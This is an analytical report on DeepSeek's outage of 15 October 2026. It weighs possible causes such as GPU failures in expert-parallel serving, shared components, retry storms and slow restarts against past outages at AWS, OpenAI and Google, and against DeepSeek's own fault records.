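Large models have a further weakness that comes from how companies divide them among chips. Much of a DeepSeek model consists of blocks of parameters called "experts", and each token uses only a few of them. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 58 layers of experts. In each layer, every token uses one shared expert and eight others that the model picks from 256.

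The experts together are too big for one graphics processor (GPU), so DeepSeek spreads them over a group of GPUs. At each layer, every GPU sends its tokens to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts, waits for the results and combines them. This is efficient because each expert can process tokens from many users at once, but the group can't start the next layer until its slowest GPU has finished.

The groups were large when DeepSeek described them in early 2025. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) summarises the published setup for V3 and R1, in which 32 GPUs worked together to read input and 144 to write output. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper on a competing model, gives a figure of 320 GPUs for writing, probably from an earlier arrangement.

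In the group of 144 GPUs, each GPU held two of the 256 experts in every layer. This gave 288 places, enough for one copy of each expert and 32 spare copies. At most 32 experts could therefore have a second copy, and at least 224 existed only once in the group. At least 112 of the 144 GPUs therefore held an expert that no other GPU in the group had.

Losing one of these GPUs affects nearly everything the group is doing. If a GPU's two experts have no copies, and the model chooses experts evenly and independently at each layer, the chance that a token avoids both experts in one layer is (248 × 247) / (256 × 255), or about 93.8 per cent. The chance of avoiding them in all 58 layers is about 2.5 per cent, so about 39 out of every 40 tokens would need the broken GPU. An answer usually has hundreds of tokens.

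Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference*, tested such a failure on DeepSeek-V3 by killing GPU processes while the model was answering requests. Existing software fixes the list of GPUs when the group starts, and the surviving GPUs keep waiting for results from the missing one. Recovery therefore required restarting the whole group, which took 348 seconds. The researchers replaced the fixed list with a table that the GPUs can change while running, and moved the lost experts to the surviving GPUs. With these changes, the group paused for 11 seconds, continued with less capacity, and paused for another 8 seconds when the repaired GPU rejoined.

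DeepSeek's published communication library, DeepEP, cannot repair a running group in this way, according to Sun and colleagues, though DeepSeek may have better software that it has not released. Such failures are not rare. Sun and colleagues cite one data centre where GPUs and machines failed at a rate of 382 times a month.

But one broken group is too small a fault to explain the outage on 15 October. A big service runs many copies of the model, and the other groups keep running when one stops. Even a full restart took less than six minutes in the test, while DeepSeek was in trouble for nearly five hours. Many groups would have had to fail together or fail to restart, which again suggests a fault in something they shared. The group sizes come from older models, and DeepSeek may run V4.1 Flash in smaller groups.

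DeepSeek's paper on V4.1 Flash partly describes what the groups share. The company runs separate sets of machines for processing images, reading input and writing output, and can enlarge each set independently. Every text answer needs both a reading machine and a writing machine, so a fault that disabled all the writing machines would stop the service even if every other machine worked. DeepSeek keeps part of the key-value cache on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours. It keeps another part, which is useful for only a few minutes, in a memory pool that uses a tenth of each machine's main memory.

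The memory pool is unlikely to have caused the outage, because DeepSeek planned for missing data there. When data is missing from the pool, the model recomputes a short stretch of text and continues with slightly less exact values. DeepSeek also limited the spread of faults in the network it used to train V3. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), each of a machine's eight GPUs used a separate network, so that congestion in one would not affect the others. However, each machine had only one connection to the storage network, and the paper gives no details of the gateway or the login system. DeepSeek's engineers clearly knew how to limit faults, but their publications mostly concern the machines that run the model, and the missing backup may have been in another part of the service.

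### The Amazon failure of October 2025

On 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, showed how one dependency can stop many services. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reported that users lost access to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Snapchat, Venmo and Disney+, among others. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how an empty entry in an internet directory caused the outage.

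Software finds a service by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the addresses of the machines to contact. For DynamoDB, a database service in northern Virginia, one Amazon program regularly planned which addresses to list, and another applied those plans. Amazon ran three independent copies of the second program in separate zones so that the failure of one would do no harm.

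That night one copy was unusually slow. While it was still working through an old plan, another copy applied a newer one and began deleting plans that were long out of date. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked that its plan was the newest, but only at the start, and by then that check was out of date. The other copy's clean-up then deleted the old plan, which removed all the addresses for DynamoDB. This left the system in a state that none of the three copies could repair, so engineers had to correct it by hand.

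Many other Amazon services used DynamoDB and failed with it. Customers could not start new virtual servers, although those already running were unaffected. Some customers also could not sign in to manage their systems. Amazon's customer support site switched to another region as planned, but a program that supplied account information then returned invalid data, which locked out legitimate users.

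The three copies did not help because the fault arose from the way they interacted. A second gateway or scheduler at DeepSeek would likewise protect the service only against faults that leave the backup working. The Amazon case also undermines the insider's argument that DeepSeek would have fixed its own bug quickly. The bug was in Amazon's own software, and its engineers found the source in 50 minutes, about as long as DeepSeek took to mark its cause as identified. They still needed more than fourteen and a half hours to restore everything.

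### A possible attack

An attacker can also stop a service, most simply by sending so many requests that real users cannot get through. DeepSeek reported large-scale malicious attacks in January 2025, just after its chatbot became popular abroad, and temporarily restricted new registrations. That history gave people some reason to wonder whether the October 2026 outage was also an attack. From outside, a flood of hostile requests looks much like a surge in ordinary traffic, and it could have overwhelmed a gateway that all the services shared.

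Liu Xingliang told Zhongxin Jingwei that there was not enough information to judge whether an attack had taken place. He warned against inferring one from the length of the outage and advised waiting for the company's account. DeepSeek has since apologised for a fault in its own system and promised to remove weaknesses in it, but has not reported an attack. If there was one, DeepSeek had a reason to report it, because doing so would have shifted some of the blame to somebody else. Its silence does not rule out an attack, since a company about to sell shares might prefer to keep quiet about a break-in, but nothing published so far points to one.

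## Why the repair took almost four hours

DeepSeek marked the cause as identified 55 minutes into the outage. It then took 3 hours and 43 minutes to put a fix in place and another 15 minutes to confirm that it had worked. About three quarters of the outage fell between the diagnosis and the fix. The explanations first differ on this point, because a shortage, a broken component and a mistaken setting require different repairs.

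DeepSeek had repaired earlier faults much faster. In December 2025, it had a fix in place 11 minutes after identifying the cause. On 6 May 2026, it went from "identified" to "resolved" in 11 minutes. Two days later, it needed 29 minutes to fix a more serious outage, according to a copy of the status entry in Pingoru's *DeepSeek incident* (2026). Whatever engineers did on those days was either impossible on 15 October or did not work.

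DeepSeek's engineers may also have known less at 9:06 than the label "identified" suggests. Both entries from May start at "identified", with no earlier "investigating" notice, so DeepSeek seems to use the label loosely. The engineers may have known which part was failing but not why, or settled on the wrong cause. In either case, they would have spent some of the 3 hours and 43 minutes on further diagnosis.

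Tian Feng told The Paper that the bottleneck was the repair, not the diagnosis. He compared restarting a large-model service to a small launch, because engineers have to reload the weights, warm up the servers and let users back in gradually.

### Restarting a large model

*Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps of a restart at the chip maker Nvidia. The software first prepares each GPU and connects it to the others in its group. Each GPU then loads its share of the weights. During the warm-up, the software runs sample requests, chooses the fastest version of each calculation and records sequences of operations that the GPU can replay later. Finally, before the group can answer users, the software measures the remaining memory and reserves it for the key-value cache.

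Loading the weights is often a small part of starting a model. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026), a small model took 74.3 seconds to start, including 6.9 seconds for loading and 24.4 for compilation. Compilation translates the model's operations into code for a particular chip, which engineers can save and reuse. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 restarted in 83 seconds on 80 of Huawei's AI processors with saved code, but that compiling from scratch could take 15 minutes. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives start times from disk for models of many sizes, and V4.1 Flash, with 552 billion parameters, would belong to the largest group.

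| Measured by | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Saereesitthipitak and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 8 GPUs, files already in memory | 96–110 seconds |
| Saereesitthipitak and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 8 GPUs, files already in memory | 151–157 seconds |
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, 80 processors, saved code | 83 seconds |
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, compilation from scratch | up to 15 minutes |
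| Yuan and colleagues | Models above 400 billion parameters, from disk | about 300 seconds |

These times are for one copy of a model. Restarting every copy together takes longer because the servers share the same storage bandwidth. DeepSeek suggests 2,000 GPUs for a large deployment, or 250 servers with eight GPUs each. If each server fetched all 511 gigabytes of V4.1 Flash from a storage system that delivers 100 gigabytes a second in total, loading would take about 21 minutes. DeepSeek splits the model among many GPUs, so the real amount of data would be smaller. Even with 15 minutes of compilation and a few minutes for the other steps, a full restart should take well under an hour.

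An empty key-value cache can slow recovery after a restart. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, which send a growing conversation back to the model at every step. About 98 per cent of the text in each request had already appeared in the one before. If that text is cached, the model processes only the other 2 per cent. With an empty cache it processes everything, which is 50 times as much. Returning users therefore need the most computation in the first minutes, until the model has processed each conversation once. DeepSeek had some protection because it keeps part of its cache on solid-state drives, where it should survive a restart. That would not have helped if the fault affected the drives or the connection to them.

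Engineers can limit this shock by letting in perhaps a tenth of the users, checking that waits stay short, and then admitting the next tenth. Ten stages of ten minutes each would add 100 minutes. Together with a slow restart, this could account for more than two hours of the repair. But a staged reopening should have brought the chatbot back for some users well before 12:49, and no outlet reported that. More likely, DeepSeek had to restart its servers more than once, or the delay had little to do with the model servers.

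### How retries can keep a service down

A service can also stay down after the original fault has gone, because people and programs resend their failed requests. OpenAI's Python software kit, for example, automatically resends a failed request twice by default, as Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*. Tian thought chatbot users who kept pressing "retry" had made DeepSeek's repair harder in the same way.

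Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a second and can answer 1,200. A fault then stops it for two minutes. Each user waits 30 seconds, gives up and tries again, up to three times. The servers do not detect that users have given up, so the old attempts stay in the queue.

| Seconds since the fault began | Attempts arriving per second | Attempts waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
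| 30–60 | 2,000 | 90,000 |
| 60–90 | 3,000 | 180,000 |
| 90–120 | 4,000 | 300,000 |
| 120–150, after the fault is gone | 4,000 | 384,000 |

After two minutes the servers work again, but they start with attempts that users have already abandoned. A new attempt has 300,000 others ahead of it and would wait 250 seconds, but its sender gives up after 30 seconds. Every answer comes too late, so each of the 1,000 requests arriving per second still produces four attempts, and the queue grows by 2,800 attempts a second even with the servers running at full capacity. Without retries, 120,000 requests would have been waiting when the fault ended, and the spare capacity of 200 requests a second would have cleared them in ten minutes.

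A server may not recover even if it drops abandoned attempts. Zhang and Wang ran a small model on one GPU and sent it 2.7 times as many requests as it could handle for 107 seconds. They then cut the load to 60 per cent of capacity for 12 minutes. Without retries, the service recovered in eight to nine minutes. With three retries per request, no request sent in those 12 minutes was answered. When they also cancelled abandoned work, only 12 to 38 per cent of requests sent in that period were answered across the three models they tested, and the service did not recover in any run. By the time a retry reached the front of the queue, its sender was typically less than half a second from giving up, so the GPU started processing the text and then discarded the work.

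Lu and colleagues found that overload can also sustain itself through the cache. Slow answers keep more conversations open, and these compete for space in the cache. The servers then delete stored text they will soon need, and rereading it slows answers further. In one test, the researchers doubled the number of new conversations for ten minutes. The share of text the servers found in the cache fell from 95 to 27 per cent, and useful output over the following hour was about 88 per cent lower than without the surge.

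Such failures have often lasted as long as DeepSeek's. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examined 22 cases of self-sustaining overload at 11 organisations. Retries kept the overload going in more than half of them, and the most common duration was four to ten hours. This is weak evidence about DeepSeek, because the study relied mainly on public incident reports, and companies rarely publish these for short outages. The original faults varied widely. Engineers' errors, including bad settings and hidden bugs, set off about 45 per cent of the cases, and surges in demand played a part in about 35 per cent.

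Programs can reduce the danger by spacing out their retries, such as by waiting one second, then two, then four, with some random variation. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes how many programs retrying at the same fixed interval hit a struggling provider in waves. Spacing works best for short faults, because many of the retries then arrive after the fault has ended. If every attempt fails, each request still produces four attempts, and the example service still receives 4,000 attempts a second.

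The service therefore needs limits of its own. If the gateway allows only one retry for every ten first attempts, the example service receives 1,100 attempts a second, which it can handle. When Zhang and Wang tested this limit, service recovered on all three models, although many requests from the surge went unanswered. Engineers can also empty the queue and admit only as many attempts as the servers can finish in time. In the example, the gateway would accept 1,200 of the 4,000 attempts and refuse the rest immediately. The 1,200 users who get an answer stop retrying, so the load falls back towards 1,000.

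A company whose gateway can do this should be able to end a retry storm fairly quickly after recognising it. Retries may well have lengthened DeepSeek's repair, but they explain most of the 3 hours and 43 minutes only if its engineers lacked such controls or tried other remedies first.

### OpenAI's slow repair in December 2024

OpenAI also diagnosed an outage quickly but repaired it slowly on 11 December 2024. According to the company's explanation, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, it ran its services on hundreds of clusters managed by Kubernetes, a program that starts software on servers and keeps track of where it runs. That afternoon, OpenAI installed a new monitoring service on every cluster. A mistake in the service's settings made every server send resource-intensive queries to the Kubernetes control system, and in the largest clusters, queries from thousands of servers overwhelmed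 it.

The servers that ran the models could mostly work without the control system, but they needed it to look up each other's addresses. Saved copies of those addresses hid the problem for up to 20 minutes while the installation continued. A trial on a test cluster had not revealed the problem because it only affected clusters above a certain size.

Engineers found the cause at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time, just as customers began to notice the outage. They only had to remove the monitoring service, but this required the control system, which was too busy to respond. They shrank the clusters, blocked new queries and added servers to the control system until they could access it. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38. Some took longer because many programs were downloading files at the same time.

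ChatGPT was fully back at 7:01, which was 3 hours and 45 minutes after engineers had found the cause. The similarity to DeepSeek's 3 hours and 43 minutes is a coincidence, but the ChatGPT outage shows that a mistake in a company's own settings can take that long to undo. ChatGPT was largely working again by 5:45, however, while DeepSeek announced no improvement until 12:49.

Tian told The Paper that recovery time depends on whether the fault also blocks the engineers' means of repair, and on how much traffic arrives meanwhile. OpenAI's engineers had the first problem. Google's engineers had a version of the second on 12 June 2025, after a bug in a new feature brought down much of Google Cloud. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* recounts that they identified the cause within 10 minutes and had rolled out a fix within 40. But in one large region, the restarting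 programs queried the same database at once and overloaded it. According to Google's report, which the software company Ventrata reproduced, that region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because Google had not made the programs wait for random intervals.

Amazon's outage of October 2025 likewise continued for almost 12 hours after AWS restored its database. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* links much of the delay to the program that manages Amazon's physical servers.

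The insider told Zhongxin Jingwei that DeepSeek would have fixed its own bug quickly. The OpenAI and Google cases further weaken that claim because both companies, like Amazon, were repairing their own mistakes. DeepSeek's repairs of 11 and 29 minutes make the claim understandable, but they show only that some of its faults were easy to fix.

### Which explanations fit the timing

If DeepSeek was short of computing power, its engineers should have seen this quickly from their own measurements. They could have limited traffic within minutes, or spent hours moving servers from research or renting more. The long repair fits a shortage only if they needed the extra servers or had no good way to limit traffic. The fix came 49 minutes after the morning peak ended at noon, when demand was probably falling. That timing fits a shortage, but a careful engineer would also choose lunchtime to reopen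 a service after any other kind of fault.

The time needed to repair a broken component depends on what the component does. Engineers can usually restart a gateway or scheduler on another machine within minutes, because it stores little that they cannot rebuild. A damaged database can take hours, since they may have to copy the data back and check it before letting users in. If a single component failed, the repair time suggests it was one that stores data, such as login records or past conversations. That would also explain why the outage affected the chatbot more than the API. This is an inference from the timing, and DeepSeek has not mentioned a database.

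A mistaken setting could explain the almost four-hour repair only if it had locked the engineers out, as happened at OpenAI, or had damaged data. A fault at a cloud partner could also explain it, but so could any other fault that is hard to repair.

DeepSeek may have stopped the chatbot deliberately as part of the repair, since it went down completely at 9:08, two minutes after DeepSeek marked the cause as identified. Stopping a service is a sensible way to end a self-sustaining overload. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) reports that suspending work ended such a state far more reliably than refusing new requests. When Lu and colleagues ended all the conversations left over from a surge, their test service recovered within two minutes. But DeepSeek's chatbot stayed down for more than three and a half hours, much longer than it takes to clear a queue. If the stop was deliberate, DeepSeek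 more likely wanted to save capacity for API customers or to repair something that the chatbot needed.

The stop may equally have been part of the fault. Only the status page may have changed at 9:08, if an engineer posted the message about the cause and then corrected the chatbot's grade two minutes later. Zhao reported that messages were already failing on phones around eight.

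## What DeepSeek's other outages say about the cause

A shortage of computing power should cause faults on busy days and fewer at night and at weekends. A broken component can fail at any hour, should disrupt every service that relies on it, and should stop causing faults once engineers have replaced it. DeepSeek logged about twenty other faults between the start of September and early December 2026, enough for a rough test of which explanation fits better.

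### The record from March to December

Almost everything known about these faults comes from DeepSeek's status page, but the available copies cover only part of the year. Pingoru's *DeepSeek Outage History* reproduces the entries from November 2025 to 8 May 2026, with their times. Pingoru no longer checks DeepSeek, so its history shows no faults in September or October. The best sources for September and early October are the news reports of 15 October, written by journalists who had looked at the status page.

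Outage trackers cover the later months. IncidentHub's *Is DeepSeek Down?* gives start times, and outages.live's *DeepSeek Platform Service is not available* (2026) gives the lengths of the November faults. Three IsAIDownNow logs record the December faults: *DeepSeek outage on 1 December 2026* (2026), *DeepSeek problems on 3 December 2026* (2026) and *DeepSeek problems on 4 December 2026* (2026). The trackers use Universal Time, so three faults fall one day later in Beijing, including one they date to 14 November.

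| Start (Beijing time) | Services | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March, 21:35 | Chat | 1 h 47 min | Pingoru |
| 30 March, 0:20 | Chat | 10 h 13 min | Pingoru |
| 15 September | Web and API | about 3 h | Liu Xiaojie |
| 2 October | Chat, both APIs | about 2 h | Zhao |
| 8 October | Not named | about 3 min | Zhao |
| 12 October (two faults) | Chat and V4.1 Flash API in one of them | 16 min or less each | Zhao |
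| 15 October, 8:11 | Chat, both APIs | 4 h 52 min | Caixin |
| 20 October | Search | 16 min or less | outages.live |
| 27 October, 15:07 | V4 Pro API | 16 min or less | IncidentHub |
| 3 November, 16:58 | Chat, both APIs | 1 h 50 min | outages.live |
| 7 November, 15:11 | Chat, both APIs, search | 45 min | outages.live |
| 15 November, 0:53 | Chat | 22 min | outages.live |
| 25 November, 9:16 | V4 Pro API | 3 min | outages.live |
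| 1 December, 15:17 | Developer platform | 14 min | IsAIDownNow |
| 4 December, 6:29 | Chat | 6 min | IsAIDownNow |
| 5 December, 7:10 | Search API | 11 min | IsAIDownNow |

No source gives the lengths of the two faults on 12 October or the faults on 20 and 27 October, but a median sets an upper limit. On 25 November, outages.live's *DeepSeek API Degraded Performance* (2026) put the median length of DeepSeek's last 11 incidents at 16 minutes. Those 11 are evidently the faults from 2 October onwards, since the numbers of incidents and days both match. The median of 11 is the sixth longest, and five faults clearly lasted longer than 16 minutes (2 and 15 October and 3, 7 and 15 November), so none of the others can have lasted longer than that.

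News outlets disagreed on how long the March outage lasted. Caixin's *DeepSeek Goes Out for 10 Hours Amid China's AI Demand Surge* (2026) reported more than ten hours, while Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Outage Lasts Over Seven Hours, Raises Reliability Questions* reported more than seven, citing Bloomberg. The status page logged two faults with 57 minutes between them. The faults lasted 12 hours in total, and nearly 13 hours passed from the start of the first to the end of the second.

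The outage of 15 October was the longest in these records to affect the API, but it was not DeepSeek's longest of the year or its first slow repair. In the second March fault, DeepSeek reported a fix at 1:24, went back to "investigating" at 2:16 and did not report another fix until 9:13.

### Why reports count 10, 13 or 18 faults

Reports available on the day of the outage gave three different totals for DeepSeek's recent faults. Liu Xiaojie counted at least ten large faults since January, meaning entries that listed a service as unavailable or abnormal. She mentioned the more frequent "degraded performance" entries separately. Caixin counted 13 faults since the start of September, most of them degraded performance and four partial outages. Zhao gave a total of at least 18 large faults for the year but did not say who had counted them or what made a fault large.

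Liu may have reached her total by counting only the larger faults. Pingoru's list has 16 entries for 2026, all between February and early May, and six have titles that describe a service as unavailable or abnormal. Adding Caixin's four partial outages gives exactly ten. This count assumes there were no large faults from June to August, a period for which no copy of the page is available, so "at least" is a sensible precaution. Counting every entry, however minor, would give 16 plus Caixin's 13, or at least 29 by the evening of 15 October. The figure of 18 could come from a threshold in between.

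Liu counted six faults in September, and the reports name five in the first half of October, for a total of 11. Caixin counted 13 over the same period. Perhaps Liu left out some minor entries, but neither outlet printed its list.

Counting by title is also risky because DeepSeek words its titles inconsistently. It called the ten-hour fault of 30 March "performance abnormal", the same phrase it used for slowdowns of a few minutes. If Liu did count by title, her total probably leaves out the longest fault of the year.

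China News Weekly counted eight faults from 2 October to 3 November, including the search error, and asked why they were becoming more frequent. But DeepSeek logged seven faults in October, only one more than in March. Two of the October faults were long and affected the API as well as the chatbot, which businesses would notice more than a higher number of faults.

### Hours lost from August to October

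Availability figures avoid the problem of what counts as a fault, but they have other problems. V4.1 Flash's API was available for 99.46 per cent of the 2,208 hours from August to October, and V4 Pro's for 99.74 per cent, so they were unavailable for 11.9 hours and 5.7 hours respectively. If the whole outage of 15 October counted as downtime, it made up about 41 per cent of the time lost on V4.1 Flash and 85 per cent of the time lost on V4 Pro.

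China News Weekly converted the same percentages into 47.3 and 22.8 hours a year and put "47 hours" in a heading beside its eight faults. Those are the hours that would be lost if the rate of these three months continued for a year. The eight faults lasted less than ten hours in total.

The V4 Pro figure cannot include both of October's long outages in full. The outage of 2 October lasted about two hours and that of 15 October almost five, which makes 6.9 hours, more than the 5.7 that V4 Pro lost in three months. DeepSeek may count partial outages at less than their full length. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, describe how OpenAI does this:

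scaled outage time = major outage time + 0.3 × partial outage time

Under this formula, 4.9 hours of partial outage on 15 October would count as 1.5 hours, about an eighth of V4.1 Flash's total and a quarter of V4 Pro's.

But a weight of 0.3 fits V4.1 Flash badly. At that weight, its 11.9 lost hours would mean almost 40 hours of partial outages in three months, while the long ones reported from 15 September onwards add up to about ten. Either August had many more hours of partial outages, or the Flash API was fully down for part of the time.

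A simpler explanation is that V4 Pro was affected for only part of the outage on 15 October. If the page counts partial outages in full and V4 Pro lost two hours on 2 October, at most 3.7 hours of downtime remain for 15 October. Reports from that morning disagree on whether V4 Pro was affected. Zhao named only the chatbot and the V4.1 Flash API at 11:46, while Liu also listed a Pro API three minutes later. V4 Pro may also have had only degraded performance for some of the time, which status pages often don't count against availability.

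V4.1 Flash also did not exist for the whole period. DeepSeek released it on 10 September, 52 days before the end of October. If the page measured its availability only from then on, 99.46 per cent means 6.7 lost hours, and the outage of 15 October would account for 72 per cent of them. But the three long outages after its release total almost ten hours, so if they counted in full, the page must have covered a longer period. It may have included the record of the model's predecessor, V4 Flash. China News Weekly gave no availability figure for the chatbot, which the 15 October outage affected most.

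### Comparison with other providers

No source gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's availability for the same three months. The closest figures, from Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, cover the 90 days to 4 September, so they overlap with DeepSeek's figures for little more than August.

| Service | Period | Availability | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI APIs | 90 days to 4 September | 99.94% | 1.3 |
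| DeepSeek V4 Pro API | August to October | 99.74% | 5.7 |
| ChatGPT | 90 days to 4 September | 99.64% | 7.8 |
| Claude API | 90 days to 4 September | 99.5% | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API | August to October | 99.46% | 11.9 |
| Claude chatbot | 90 days to 4 September | 99.4% | 13.0 |

DeepSeek's API was much less reliable than OpenAI's but, even with the outage of 15 October included, about as reliable as Anthropic's. Each company measures its reliability by its own rules, so small differences between their figures aren't meaningful. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are also averages over many models and types of account, so they look better than the figures for their worst-affected models would.

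DeepSeek's lost time was more concentrated than OpenAI's. OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July and 19 in August, compared with DeepSeek's seven in October, but OpenAI's page covers far more products. Analysis by the network-testing company Ookla suggests that reliability was a problem across the industry. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, Ookla counted six days in the first quarter of 2025 on which American users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with one of four big AI apps, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

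Chu and colleagues collected every outage and incident that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had publicly reported up to August 2024. These covered eight services, none of them DeepSeek's. The study divided each incident into the same stages that DeepSeek's status page uses, so the outage of 15 October can be compared with ChatGPT's averages.

| Stage | ChatGPT, mean | DeepSeek, 15 October |
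|---|---|---|
| Investigating | 0.65 h | 0.92 h |
| Repairing | 1.64 h | 3.72 h |
| Checking the fix | 1.73 h | 0.25 h |

DeepSeek took a fairly normal time to diagnose the problem, but repairing it took more than twice as long as ChatGPT's average. The median incident in the study lasted about an hour. OpenAI resolved 74 per cent of its incidents within three hours and 92 per cent within ten, so an outage of nearly five hours was long but not extraordinary.

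The study also makes it harder to infer anything from DeepSeek's silence about the cause, because most of the company's competitors didn't explain their outages either. Only 6 per cent of the incident reports included a postmortem, a later account of what went wrong.

### Times of day

Pingoru and the trackers list start times for 32 faults between November 2025 and early December 2026. Eighteen of them began on a weekday between 9:00 and 12:00 or 14:00 and 18:00, the hours for which DeepSeek now charges peak prices. Those hours make up 21 per cent of the week, so about seven of the 32 faults would have begun in them by chance.

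This supports the shortage view, but less than it seems to, because engineers also work in those hours and many faults begin when somebody changes software or settings. Chu and colleagues found the same pattern at OpenAI and Anthropic, with more incidents on weekdays and a peak between 8:00 and 16:00 in California, where both companies are based. A company may also overlook a short fault at three in the morning.

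Six of the 32 faults began between 15:00 and 15:30. There is no obvious reason for traffic to jump then, an hour after the afternoon peak begins, but a team might well install updates at a regular time after lunch. However, this cluster was found by searching through the data, so it could be due to chance.

Several faults happened when a shortage was least likely. The ten-hour fault in March began just after midnight and lasted through the quietest part of the night. Caixin reported that developers speculated it was caused by an update for a new model, changes to the systems behind the chatbot or a surge in users. A surge would better explain the earlier fault that Sunday evening than the long one that followed. IsDown's *DeepSeek Outage History* attributes the earlier fault to server overload, but the status entry gives no cause, and IsDown's summary seems to mix the official updates with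 complaints from users who saw "server busy".

The outage of 7 November hit the chatbot, search and both APIs on a Saturday afternoon. V4.1 Flash's traffic on OpenRouter rose about ninefold in the week of 19 to 25 October, but DeepSeek logged only a short search error that week. Some of that traffic may have gone to other companies' servers.

A chronic shortage should also have caused faults more often. There were 36 weekdays between 16 October and 4 December, each with seven peak hours. DeepSeek logged a fault in the chatbot or a model's API during those hours on only three of those days, 27 October, 3 November and 25 November. The October fault and the 25 November fault were short and affected only V4 Pro. The page may not record ordinary slowness, and users may have waited longer on other days, but whatever stopped the service on 15 October did not happen every time it was busy.

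### Services that failed together

The services affected are better evidence of the cause than the times of the faults. The four faults since the start of October that lasted more than half an hour all affected the chatbot and both APIs. Every fault known to have affected only one service ended within 22 minutes. DeepSeek's engineers can evidently fix a fault in one service quickly, and the slow repairs have involved something that the services share.

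That could be a component or a shared pool of servers. Some faults may also spread further because they last for hours.

The March outage is an exception because both of its faults affected only the chatbot, as did seven others on Pingoru's list between 28 February and 20 April. The chatbot therefore probably relies on something that API customers do not need, or runs on its own servers. Either would fit its complete stop on 15 October.

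AI companies' chatbots and APIs often fail on the same day. According to Chu and colleagues, OpenAI's API had an outage on 49 per cent of the days on which ChatGPT had one. For Anthropic's API and Claude, the figure was 83 per cent. Pingoru's list and the autumn record show faults in DeepSeek's chatbot on 28 days, and in its API on 16 of those, or 57 per cent. DeepSeek's figure falls between the other two, so the company does not appear unusually bad at keeping its services separate. However, its figure includes minor slowdowns that Chu and colleagues may not have counted as outages.

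Microsoft has been much better at containing faults on its own cloud. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 serious incidents there between April and June 2025. About 96 per cent affected a single endpoint, the address at which one model receives requests. Containing faults is easier for Microsoft because it runs many separate models for business customers, but the figure shows that a fault in one model does not have to spread to the others.

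The same study does not give odds on the cause of the DeepSeek outage, because its categories do not match the dispute. Ranganathan and colleagues attributed about 60 per cent of the incidents to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and about 20 per cent to infrastructure. They put a lack of computing capacity under infrastructure, together with broken machines, but put exhausted resources and timeouts under the inference engine, so an overload could fall into either group. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), also based on Microsoft's incidents, instead names infrastructure as the main cause.

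The record of outages fits a fault in a shared part of the service better than it fits a constant shortage, though a shortage could have made such faults worse.

### Faults since the promised overhaul

After the outage, DeepSeek promised to prevent similar problems. On 3 November, 19 days later, the status page again had the title "DeepSeek Web/API Partially Unavailable" and listed the same three services. Users saw a notice that the server was busy, according to IT Home's *DeepSeek 网页 / API 服务出现部分中断，官方正在排查* (2026). That outage lasted 110 minutes.

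Four days after that, the same title appeared a third time. IT Home's *DeepSeek 网页 / API 服务突发部分中断，提示“服务器暂时不可用”* (2026) reported the same notice users had seen on 15 October, "server temporarily unavailable". DeepSeek said it had put a fix in place one minute after the logged start, but the fault lasted 45 minutes. Either the first fix was not enough or the company spent most of that time checking it.

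DeepSeek broke its promise, as most customers would have understood it, within three weeks. The company could reply that "similar" meant having the same cause, and that it had removed that cause. Outsiders cannot check this because DeepSeek has not said what caused any of the three outages.

The faults have become less serious, however. The nine faults DeepSeek logged between 16 October and 5 December lasted a total of about four hours, less than the outage of 15 October. Since 7 November, none has lasted longer than 22 minutes or affected both the chatbot and the API at once.

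The lack of long joint outages in the 28 days after 7 November may still be luck. Between 1 September and 7 November, a period of 68 days, DeepSeek had five outages of 45 minutes or more that affected both services. If such outages came at random at that rate, the chance of none in the following 28 days would be e^(−28 × 5/68), or about 13 per cent. If the improvement is real, proper backups for DeepSeek's shared components could explain it, since they would stop the large joint outages but not small faults in single services. Adding servers to a shared pool could have the same effect, and DeepSeek has not announced that it finished either.

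## Whether the refund and the explanation were enough

DeepSeek apologised to its API customers less than five hours after the service came back. In the notice, which Wallstreetcn carried at 17:54, it promised to refund everything each account had spent from 8 to 14 October. It issued the refund automatically as account credit, and deducts API charges from that credit before using the customer's own money. Many users had received it by 18:14, according to Yang, and Yicai cited a user who said it had no expiry date.

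The amounts users posted on social media ranged from a few tenths of a yuan to more than 1,000 yuan (about $149 at Yicai Global's rate). The real maximum is probably higher, because businesses with much larger bills have little reason to post their amounts. Some users called the compensation sincere, while others joked about a "Liang-style quota reset", a reference to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

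### What the credit was worth

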